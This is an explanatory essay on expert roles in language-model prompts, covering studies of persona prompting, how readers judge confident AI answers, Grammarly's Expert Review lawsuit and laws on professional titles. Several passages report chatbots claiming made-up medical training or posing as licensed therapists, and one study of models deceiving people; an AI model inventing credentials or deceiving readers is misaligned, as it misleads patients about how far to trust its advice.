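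The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1450 to 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should take about 93% of the points against one rated 1000.

This happened only at a low temperature, where moves are chosen with little randomness. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move about as often as the humans did, including their blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all the experts contribute equally on every kind of position, a model that copies their average in this way cannot beat the best of them. Near a temperature of zero, the model always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote.

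Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and 10% choose each of six worse moves. A model that copies this mix will play the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move will play it every time. But if the other 60% all make the same tempting blunder, the second model will blunder every time and do worse than the people it learned from.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players' mistakes vary less. In common positions, moves varied less in that set of games than in the other two. Lichess players rated 1500 are far below grandmaster level, so the effect may disappear well below expert level.

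Zhang and colleagues write that their models removed errors and showed no evidence of finding solutions that a human expert couldn't. This fits with most of the improvement coming from a small number of positions, since avoiding one blunder can decide a game.

Some of the same researchers extended the idea from moves to facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who wrote about it. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest, a GPT-2 model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly.

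The assumption that errors are independent is optimistic, because people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues therefore also simulated specialists, who knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mainly about what they knew. With enough specialists, the model got nearly everything right. It did better the more closely each specialist kept to familiar subjects, because most of the people writing about a subject then understood it.

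The hardest test required combining two facts that no single expert knew together. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, got 34% of these questions right, compared with about 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60%. A model can therefore put together an answer that none of its sources could have given, at least in a small fictional world described in very regular sentences.

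### What an expert role would need

A copy can beat the original only if it learns from real past decisions whose errors differ from case to case or from judge to judge, so that they cancel out. The judges also mustn't all share a bias, because averaging won't remove it. Goldberg quotes a warning from 1965 that if judges all misunderstand a cue, a formula fitted to their decisions will contain the same error.

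The prompt "You are an emergency physician" contains no examples of a physician's decisions. Any benefit the model gained in training from averaging over many physicians' writings is also available without the prompt.

The best argument for an expert role comes from Abreu and colleagues' specialists. On some subjects, such as diet or back pain, laypeople may write far more than specialists, and the majority view in the training text could be wrong. A role might then shift the model towards the specialists' answers. In the simulation, though, the model didn't need a label to identify which expert to follow, because the subject of the question was enough. A role should therefore help mainly where popular and expert opinion differ, and only if later training hasn't already taught the model to prefer the experts. That would fit the tiny gains Luz de Araujo and colleagues found from matching the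 expert's field to the question.

Giving one model many roles doesn't produce independent judges either, since the 2,368 invented economists gave nearly identical forecasts. A simpler way to remove inconsistency is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. This needs no role, and it gives the right answer if the model is right in 15 of 25 tries. But it can't correct a mistake the model makes in 15 of 25 tries, and there is no particular reason to expect that calling the model a physician would.

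A prompt that names one person has less to average, because it invokes only one judge. Even a famous person's books and interviews seldom pair the facts of a case with a verdict, and they leave out decisions the person never discussed. Greater consistency barely helps a person whose judgement is consistently bad. A pundit who applies one big idea to everything might have a G of 0.3, an Re of 0.7, an Rs of 0.95 and a C of 0. That pundit scores 0.20, and a perfectly consistent copy scores 0.21.

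A person-specific record comes closest to meeting the conditions, since it can contain real decisions. Goldberg's results suggest that it needn't be enormous, at least when the cues are already numbers. In the group of patients whom the clinicians judged most accurately, formulas built from 33 cases beat 62% of the clinicians. But a language model that reads such a record isn't a fixed formula, and its judgement may change when someone rewords the case. That would bring back some of the inconsistency that made the expert worth replacing. The model can also use details that a standard form leaves out, so it might keep some of the valid judgement that a formula loses.

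Graham and colleagues' study of copies of finance chiefs doesn't show which effect is larger, because it measured how closely the copies matched the chiefs, not how accurate the copies were. To find out, researchers would have to score both the copy and the expert against the outcomes of new cases. They should also score an equally weighted sum of the same cues, which takes much less computation than a language model and beat the models of judges in all five of Dawes's comparisons.

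## How expert-sounding text changes what readers believe

A researcher can check the judgement of a cardiologist, or of a language model emulating one, against what later happened to the patients. But a man who asks the model why his chest tightens on the stairs has only its reply, so he has to judge it by how it reads.

Telling a model to answer as a cardiologist could affect a reader's judgement through the text of the answer, even if the reader never sees the instruction. For the role to gain authority this way, it has to change the text, and those changes have to make readers trust answers more, whether or not the answers are right. Researchers have tested these two steps separately, with different questions, models and people.

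### What the role does to the text

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* provides the most direct evidence on the first step. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. In one, someone who had had chest pain for three days, worse on the stairs, wanted to know whether to worry. The model answered every question with no role, with a simple title such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and with a role from a set of 38 that the researchers had written in advance. They matched these roles to questions in two ways. In the more successful one, a search program made a shortlist and another model, Gemini Flash, chose from it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

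| Score | No role | Simple title | Best-matched role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Overall | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The overall scores were almost identical because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity roughly cancelled out. Answers written with the matched roles were also much longer and often contained more caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations.

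Some of this is the model following instructions, since the researchers wrote the 38 roles to encourage professional terminology. The simple title is a better test of what a role does by itself. It produced about two-thirds of the gain in depth and half of the loss in clarity, and did not change accuracy. It also slightly lowered the safety score, so the higher safety score of the matched roles may come more from their wording than from the job title.

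The matched roles did best on questions that asked for advice. They scored 4.46 in medicine and 4.45 in psychology, against 4.39 in both fields with no role. Across all 850 advisory questions, the lead was only 0.03. On 284 questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the model scored higher with no role (4.44 against 4.32).

All these scores come from one AI grader, and such graders tend to favour long, professional-looking answers. Haiku's lower marks for clarity show that the grader didn't reward length on every measure, but it had no answer key, so even its accuracy score is an opinion. The depth score is more useful here because it shows that the answers looked more expert to at least one kind of reader, though it doesn't show whether patients would agree.

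### The gap between what models know and what readers think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from the text alone. 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions.

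The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which readers don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false.

They describe two differences between readers and models. The calibration gap is the difference in expected calibration error:

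calibration gap = readers' calibration error − model's calibration error

The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each can tell right answers from wrong ones, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

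discrimination gap = model's AUC − readers' AUC

| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | Gap | AUC: model | AUC: readers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.160 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.137 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.024 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.188 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues wanted examples from every level of model confidence, so they included unusually many that the models got wrong. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected 85% would have had a fair idea of the model's general ability but overestimated its accuracy in the experiment by 22 points.

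The discrimination gap is harder to dismiss, because a general impression of how good a model is doesn't help readers identify its mistakes. Readers spotted mistakes only slightly better than chance. They did no better with GPT-4o mini, even though its calibration gap had almost disappeared.

Most participants knew little about the topics themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic weren't significantly better at judging the model's answers on it.

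Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested whether labels change how people see a chatbot's answers. They showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, some with a confidence rating or a note about sources. The labels had a small effect on people's impressions, but it disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical about the medical answers whatever the label, so readers may accept a doctor-like reply less readily than confident gardening advice.

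### Certain wording and longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models explain the same answers in nine ways, combining three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

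Another 179 people rated these. Each step up in the certainty of the wording raised their confidence, with a Bayes factor above 100, meaning the results were over 100 times more probable if the wording made a difference than if it didn't. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, with a Bayes factor of 25 for long against short and above 100 for short against the briefest. But the extra text didn't help readers find the errors, as their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest.

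Some of the effect of wording came from the content of the explanations. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered A to a physics question, but its explanation said it wasn't sure and ended by stating that the correct answer was D. That contradiction could lower a reader's confidence regardless of tone. For a further experiment with 81 people, the models therefore rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less sure. The results followed the same pattern, which suggests that tone matters as well.

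Readers can judge a model's answers better when the doubt it expresses matches its internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where GPT-3.5's wording matched its internal confidence, readers' calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150, and their AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, calibration error was 0.203 and AUC was 0.649, both still better than with the default explanations.

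An expert role would therefore help readers if it made a model hedge more on answers that are more likely to be wrong. Adding "consult a professional" to every reply wouldn't help them decide which replies to doubt. The tests of expert roles haven't shown that these roles make models hedge where they should, or even that they reliably make models state more confidence in their answers.

Longer answers aren't always more convincing. Friedman, Nyanyo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals check 15 answers from GPT-5 to critical-thinking questions. The researchers estimated that participants had a 54% chance of catching a wrong answer if it was of medium length, 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. Only seven of the answers were wrong, so each figure is based on about two or three questions. The researchers had also made the errors by changing the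 conclusion and leaving the reasoning alone. Perhaps the short answers gave readers too little reasoning to check, while the long ones made the contradiction harder to spot.

According to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the models' messages were longer, more complex and less hedged than those of human persuaders. That doesn't show which of these features, if any, made the models more persuasive. Their advantage shrank as the experiment went on, possibly because participants got used to the style.

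Explanations tend to increase people's reliance on a model's right and wrong answers alike, while sources that people can check reduce reliance on the wrong ones, according to the summary of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) in *PaperTrail* (2026). Telling a model "You are a leading cardiologist" is an easy way to get more explanation, but it doesn't give the model any sources.

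### Confident wording in other languages

Readers' reactions to certainty also depend on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, and told them to express certainty or doubt in every answer. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% to 18% of the time in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

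To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each language except Mandarin, in which the models hardly ever hedged. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. They did half the task in English. The researchers then multiplied how often people relied on strong wording by how often such answers were wrong:

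overreliance risk = reliance on strong wording × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

| Language | Reliance on strong wording | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

So out of 100 strongly worded answers in Japanese, about 15 would be wrong, and a reader would rely on 12 of those. This calculation combines results from two different sets of questions and assumes that people trust wrong answers as readily as right ones. That assumption had to hold in the experiment because participants never saw the answers, but a reader who sees the whole reply might notice that something is wrong.

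GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in the other languages, but the bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging may have protected them less than it should have. If a model is told to answer like a careful doctor, readers might therefore take its hedges as a warning in English but as an ordinary way of speaking in Japanese.

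Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", than on strong expressions of certainty. A model playing a cardiologist could therefore seem sure without saying that it is certain.

### Whether the two steps join up

No published experiment appears to have given readers answers written with and without an expert role and measured how often they relied on the wrong ones. The idea that expert roles make readers trust errors is therefore an inference from separate studies, and the effect could be the opposite. The matched roles made answers longer, which should raise readers' confidence, but also added caveats, which could lower it. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations of quiz answers, and people may read advice about their own chest differently.

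The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult. A model would answer the same questions with and without the expert role, and each reader would see one version, with nothing to show whether the role was used. Researchers would then record how often readers acted on right and wrong answers. Keeping the versions the same length would show whether any effect came from more than the word count.

In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people told a chatbot about a bad habit or a difficult feeling. Some of them first saw a five-second display of the chatbot's "thinking", which included a promise of expert guidance based on evidence. The researchers used the same prompting to produce the final suggestions in every group. Participants saw the chatbot with the expert thinking as competent and trustworthy, so a claim of expertise can improve a chatbot's image without improving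 its advice. The experiment measured only impressions, not whether people followed bad suggestions.

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, did measure that, with a surprising result. They showed 61 community health workers in rural India mocked-up chatbot replies and asked whether they would follow the advice, half of which was wrong. The same advice came in a neutral voice, as what most local colleagues do, as a story about one colleague, or as a health department guideline. The reported percentages for routine and contested questions correspond to these totals:

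| Voice | Would follow right advice | Would follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Most local colleagues | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| One colleague's story | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The official voice made the workers far better at rejecting bad advice, while the friendly colleague's voice led them to accept nearly all of it. They also liked the friendly version best and the official one least. Several said the formal style reminded them of their training or made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew.

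That explanation also limits what the result can tell us about patients. The questions came from the workers' own training, so they could check a false guideline from memory, whereas a patient has nothing to compare a cardiologist's reply with. The numbers are also small. The errors in the official voice may have been easier to spot, because the researchers didn't perfectly balance the questions across the voices. They also wrote the replies by hand and gave each chatbot a name and a picture, so the study didn't test a language model playing an expert. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a more authoritative tone always makes people more gullible.

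Whether text sounds like a doctor also depends on the doctors a reader has met. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults in Bangalore two chatbots that made the same diagnoses. One followed clinical guidelines, and the other over-prescribed in ways common locally, such as giving antibiotics for a cold. Most participants preferred the second, and some said it sounded more like a doctor. If a model playing a typical local doctor copied such habits, it could gain these readers' trust by giving worse advice.

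Readers' experience with a particular model also affects how readily they believe it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people who had resisted a model's attempt to deceive them were much less likely to go along with it afterwards. An expert-sounding reply may therefore be less persuasive once a reader has caught the model in an error, though people who ask for medical advice often never find out whether it was right.

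### When fuller advice is better advice

Even if expert roles make readers more trusting, that isn't always bad for them. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions, and a role makes readers follow 80% of its answers instead of 70% without making them any better at spotting mistakes. They would then follow 56 right answers instead of 49, and 24 wrong ones instead of 21. The seven extra right answers would outweigh the three extra wrong ones unless following a wrong answer did more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as much harm as following a right one did good. That trade-off might be acceptable for gardening advice, but probably not for advice about chest pain.

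A better argument for the fuller answers is that they can be much more useful without being more accurate. "See a doctor this week" may be right for the man whose chest tightens on the stairs. A reply that also tells him to call an ambulance if the pain comes on at rest, and to note how long each episode lasts, might get the same accuracy score but help him much more. In a quiz, the answer is a letter or a name, and extra sentences can do little except make it more or less convincing. This difference may be why the matched roles scored better on advice, and it fits with the clinicians' preference for medical roles on safety questions in the experiments by Abdullahi and colleagues.

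Raghunath and colleagues found that extra text can also lead people towards better treatment. They showed another 100 people the guideline advice with an added sentence of explanation, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold. Preferences shifted towards the guideline advice among both more and less educated participants.

The loss of clarity counts against the longer answers, since a warning is no use to a patient who gives up before reaching it. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to check what readers understood and did, such as whether they could say afterwards when to call an ambulance. The benefit also may not depend on giving the chatbot a role. A patient can ask which symptoms would make this an emergency, and Raghunath and colleagues' extra sentence didn't require the chatbot to be a doctor.

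## Expert titles and real names on AI products

A company can show a title such as "AI doctor" or the name of a well-known writer beside a chatbot's answer without changing the answer. Any trust that comes from the label alone gives the model more authority but does not improve its judgement.

### Earned and assigned titles

The argument that such labels mislead people goes like this:

1. People take a professional title as evidence that advice is reliable.
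2. A title that someone earned through training and exams really is evidence of that.
3. A title that comes from a prompt isn't, because any model can have it for free.
4. So the title makes people trust a model more without giving them a reason to.

Suppose 100 people in a town give medical advice. Fifty are good at it and answer 90% of questions correctly, and the other fifty answer 60% correctly. A patient who picks one at random gets a right answer 75% of the time. The town then introduces a licensing exam, which 90% of the good advisers pass and 20% of the poor ones do, so 45 good advisers and 10 poor ones get a licence. A patient who picks a licensed adviser now gets a right answer 85% of the time:

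(45 × 90% + 10 × 60%) / 55 ≈ 85%

An unlicensed adviser is right only 63% of the time.

Suppose the town has 100 chatbots with the same mix of good and poor, and every developer adds "You are a doctor" to the prompt. If the prompt doesn't change the answers, a patient who picks a chatbot with the title gets a right answer 75% of the time, as before. A patient who expects 85%, as they could from a licensed human doctor, will overestimate the chatbot's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

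The strength of a title as evidence depends on how much more often good advisers have it than poor ones:

strength = share of good advisers with the title / share of poor advisers with the title

If 0.9 of good advisers and 0.2 of bad ones hold a medical licence, having one multiplies the odds that an adviser is good by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. A prompt can give the title of doctor to any model, good or bad, so the ratio is 1 / 1 = 1 and the title should not change the patient's opinion. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a qualification is informative to employers because able people can get it with less effort than others. A medical degree plausibly works like that, but typing "You are a doctor" takes the same effort for a good model as for a bad one. A doctor can also lose a licence for bad practice, and a system prompt carries no such penalty.

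A person's title is better evidence of expertise in some fields than in others. Tetlock found that a doctorate or a professorship added almost nothing to the accuracy of political forecasts, so even when "leading economist" describes a person, it may be poor evidence that they can predict next year's inflation. Titles are stronger evidence in fields like medicine, where exams test much of what the job requires.

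Some labelled products are more than an ordinary model with a title. A company might train its "AI doctor" on clinical cases, or have it search treatment guidelines before it answers. Suppose that 60% of the good chatbots in the town carry the title but only 30% of the poor ones do, because developers who have done the extra work are more eager to advertise it. The title then has a strength of 2, and a chatbot that carries it is right 80% of the time. But the title stays informative only while something, such as a law or the fear of bad publicity, deters the other developers from using it. A patient would learn more from knowing which guidelines the product searches and how it did in tests.

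The expert role can also change the model's answers, for better or worse, as it did in the triage experiments by Abdullahi and colleagues. A patient who sees only the title can't tell how the role affected the answers he gets.

Even unearned trust might do some good by accident. If people expect a chatbot to be right 60% of the time and it is right 85% of the time, a title that raises their expectation to 75% makes it more accurate. It is quite possible that people underestimate the best models of late 2026 in this way. But the same title would also raise expectations of a chatbot that is right only half the time, and it doesn't help people identify either chatbot's wrong answers.

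The remaining claim, that people believe the title, may not hold for someone who has just typed "You are a leading cardiologist." That person knows the title came from their own prompt and might discount it completely. Experiments could test whether people do this.

### Whether people believe the label

In the classic experiment, Nass, Reeves and Leshner (1996) showed people the same news and entertainment segments on television sets with different labels. Some people watched everything on a set labelled "news and entertainment television". Others watched the news on a "news television" and the entertainment on an "entertainment television". According to a review of *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass's book on this and similar work, the people with specialist sets rated the news as more informative and objective, and the entertainment as more relaxing and enjoyable.

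The participants in the experiment presumably knew that a television doesn't make the programmes it shows. If a sign on the set could still improve their opinion of the news, then knowing that a title is empty may not be enough to protect people from its influence. But the participants only rated the segments, so the experiment didn't test whether the sign would affect their actions. Some may also have taken the sign as a hint about what they were supposed to notice.

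Dijkstra and colleagues (1998) showed 84 people advice backed by the same arguments but attributed either to an expert system or to a human adviser. Participants thought the expert system more objective and rational. In a further experiment, Dijkstra (1999) found that people often agreed with an expert system even when its advice was incorrect. Such agreement is better evidence of reliance than a rating is. This work is less useful for separating the effect of the word "expert" from the effect of the computer, because it compared the expert system with a person, not with a program under a less impressive name.

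A more recent experiment points the other way on computers. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants rated their trust in health information that either people or a language model had written, under a label that was sometimes false:

| Who wrote the text | Trust when the label said "human" | Trust when the label said "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.67 | 3.56 |
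| A language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The human label raised trust by about 0.13 points on average, roughly a fifth of the typical spread in the scores. The effect was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and about the same size for human and model writing. The text itself mattered more than the label, since people trusted the model's writing 0.23 points more than the human writing. The most trusted text of all was the model's writing falsely labelled as human, so labelling it honestly reduced trust.

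Labels that indicate whether a human was involved can affect trust in AI advice. There is weaker evidence that a specialist title affects trust in something openly described as AI. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment with a preregistered analysis, compared ChatGPT with an "AI nurse", which the researchers described as a custom system trained on credible medical data. They expected people to treat this description as a sign of expertise, but found no overall difference between ChatGPT and the nurse.

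That weakens the argument more than it may seem to, because the nurse had both a professional title and a claim of special training, and participants still didn't trust it more than a general chatbot. The researchers offer several explanations. Each participant saw only one of the two, so nobody could compare them directly. People may also assume that general AI systems already know about health, and ChatGPT has a reputation that an invented nurse lacks. If the last explanation is right, the experiment compared a title with a famous brand, and the two could have had equally large effects. An unnamed general chatbot would have been a better baseline.

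People also respond to what the advice says. In *But it sounded confident*, participants' trust ratings were about two points lower for inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot than for accurate advice (p < 0.001). Their confidence in their own health literacy was not significantly associated with their trust. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, however, readers could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones on exam and trivia questions. The errors in the medical advice may have been more obvious. A title can mislead readers most when they can't see anything wrong with the answer, which is also when they most want an expert.

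The experiments by Cox and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues, on promises of expert guidance and on labels, also point in different directions. Labels seem to raise trust sometimes, usually by a modest amount, and nobody has shown that "AI doctor" reliably does so. Apart from Dijkstra's work on expert systems, these experiments measured what people thought of the advice, not whether they followed bad advice.

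### Grammarly's Expert Review

A famous name implies more than an expert title because it suggests one particular person's judgement. In August 2025 Grammarly, a writing assistant with about 40 million daily users, introduced Expert Review, which gave paying customers comments on their drafts under the names of well-known writers, journalists and scholars. The company hadn't asked the people it named, who included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996.

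The investigative journalist Julia Angwin was also on the list. Her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes what a customer saw. The program first displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece", then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" with a short account of her career. It put her name and a brief comment, such as "Lead with personal stake" or "Sharpen the opening", next to particular passages. Clicking a comment showed a longer suggestion, which the program described as "inspired" by the expert, and a button to insert an example into the draft.

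In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, the technology journalist Casey Newton reports finding a disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page. In it, Grammarly described the references to experts as "for informational purposes only" and denied any affiliation or endorsement. On the same page, the company promised "insights from leading professionals, authors, and subject-matter experts".

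Newton, who was on the list, tried the feature on a colleague's report of a protest. The suggestion under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, was to open with sensory details such as "chalk dust in the air". The suggestion under the name of Kara Swisher, a journalist Newton knows well, was to add a digression, which was nothing like the blunt advice she gives him. Angwin told *Wired* that the suggestions under her name were "kind of actively making it worse", according to Gizmodo's *Grammarly Allegedly ‘Misappropriated’ Names of Journalists, Says Class Action Suit*.

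The people named had strong reasons to dislike the feature, so their reviews aren't a fair test of it. A fair test would compare the program's comments on the same drafts with and without the names, but no one seems to have published one. Still, there is good reason to doubt that the names improved the advice. As PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* explains, published books and articles don't show what an editor said about the drafts. Even a copy trained on everything Angwin has published would have few of her editing decisions to learn from. In one case, the program drew on a sociologist, a novelist and a professor of writing, and produced the advice "Replace repetition with vivid, varied sentence patterns."

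It isn't clear that Grammarly's feature used much of anyone's work. Angwin alleges that Grammarly analysed her writing to work out what advice she would give. Shishir Mehrotra, who runs Grammarly's parent company Superhuman, said the feature drew on publicly available information from other companies' language models. That sounds more like prompting a model with a person's name than giving it a record of that person's work, and it would explain why the advice was so generic.

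After *Wired* and *The Verge* reported on the feature in early March 2026, the company offered to remove experts who asked by email. On 11 March it withdrew Expert Review, and Angwin sued the same day. Mehrotra apologised and said that the feature "missed the mark". But he also said that it had got very little use, that the company had announced its removal before the suit, and that the legal claims had no merit. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) reports his plan for a new version that would do more for both users and experts.

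Mehrotra didn't concede that the feature had impersonated anyone. CJR's *Natural Writer* (2026) recounts his interview with Nilay Patel, the editor of *The Verge*, whose name the feature had also used. Mehrotra argued that people who publish their work hope others will use it and credit them, and that crediting someone requires using their name. Patel replied that talking to Mehrotra and then guessing what he would say is very different from having a chatbot make something up and putting Mehrotra's name on it. A footnote to Carreyrou's book credits him by sending the reader to a sentence he wrote, but he never wrote the advice about chalk dust.

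Angwin brought the case in federal court in New York, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent. She alleges unjust enrichment and violations of California's common-law right of publicity, a California statute on the commercial use of names, and New York's equivalent. She wants an injunction, damages and the profits Superhuman made from the names. The amount in dispute is over $5 million, the threshold for this kind of class action in federal court. According to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the case went to Judge John G. Koeltl. Superhuman has said it will fight the claims.

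### The person named and the person advised

In her complaint, Angwin objects that Grammarly used her name without asking and that its customers may have thought the advice was hers. All four legal claims concern the use of the names. She alleges that the company designed the feature to make customers believe the experts were involved, but she asks for nothing on the customers' behalf. Even her example of a student who gets a bad grade after taking the advice is about the risk that the student might blame her.

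To win a right of publicity claim under California's common law, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. It doesn't matter whether the product's advice was good or whether anyone believed she had written it. *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026) contrasts this right with copyright, which concerns the copying of creative work. A company could therefore settle every copyright claim over its training data and still be liable for using people's names.

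Consent would solve the problem of using someone's name without permission, but it could still leave customers misled about the advice they are getting. After Grammarly copied a *PC Gamer* writer, another AI company offered him $2,000 for permission to do the same. If he had accepted, customers would still have had no reason to think that the advice matched what he would say, and his agreement might have made them more likely to believe it did, because it would look like an endorsement.

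Newton points out that anyone can paste a draft into an ordinary chatbot and ask it to edit "the way Casey Newton would", without his permission and without paying him. He objects to this too, but thinks Grammarly's version was worse because Grammarly chose the names and charged for them. A person who types that request into a chatbot knows that Newton isn't involved. Grammarly's customers didn't pick the expert, and the program presented the name as the result of a search for someone suitable, so the name looked like information about who was qualified to comment.

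John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that Grammarly had used scholars' names "to make the AI feedback feel more credible and domain-specific". Kaag himself agreed to let a company called Rebind use his words in a program. He recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden*, and the program quotes him verbatim, with attribution, in conversation with the reader. It can quote him only on questions he has already discussed, which is roughly the limit that a named-person prompt appears to remove.

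### Laws on professional titles

Professional licensing laws aim to protect the public rather than the person whose name is on the product. California already banned people from using protected health care titles without a licence. Assembly Bill 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies those bans to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also forbids an AI system's advertising or functions from using any term, letter or phrase that implies that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the licensing boards enforce the law.

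The word "functions" can cover what the chatbot writes as well as the advertisements. A model that tells patients about its medical school and thousands of operations, as some did when playing a neurosurgeon, could get its developer into trouble even if the home page never mentions doctors.

Other states have concentrated on mental health. Nevada passed a law in 2025 that bars AI providers from claiming their systems can provide professional mental health care, or from calling them therapists or psychiatrists. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned companies from offering therapy through AI, even if it is honestly labeled, unless a licensed professional conducts it. That same month, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Meta AI Studio and Character.AI over chatbots that had allegedly posed as licensed mental health professionals and made up qualifications.

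A separate and growing number of state laws impose civil or criminal liability for AI content that copies someone's identity, likeness or voice, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Is This Real?* (September 2026). Like Angwin's case, these laws mostly treat the person copied as the injured party. The New York provision she relies on protects only living people, so it would not cover Sagan.

The official action that came closest to examining whether a title was deserved was the US Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000, and the final order of early 2025 stops it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has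 evidence. This is much closer to Goldman's test of a track record than a ban on the word "doctor" is, because it treats a title as a claim about performance, which the company can make if the claim is true.

Most expert roles fall outside the licensing rules because most expertise needs no licence. Anyone can use titles like "world-class Python developer", "leading economist" and "expert forecaster", and only the general law on deceptive advertising restricts a company that uses them to sell a chatbot. The licensing rules also don't measure accuracy. A chatbot that claimed to be a licensed cardiologist would break California's law even if its advice were excellent, while poor advice would not break it if the chatbot admitted to being a machine.

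They also barely apply to a person who types the role into a chatbot at home, since that person isn't developing or deploying anything. It's unclear how far a developer is responsible when its general chatbot adopts the role. A company that wants its chatbot to sound like a doctor without the legal risk could probably take the title off the screen, train the model never to claim a licence, and leave "You are a leading cardiologist" in the system prompt, where patients won't see it.
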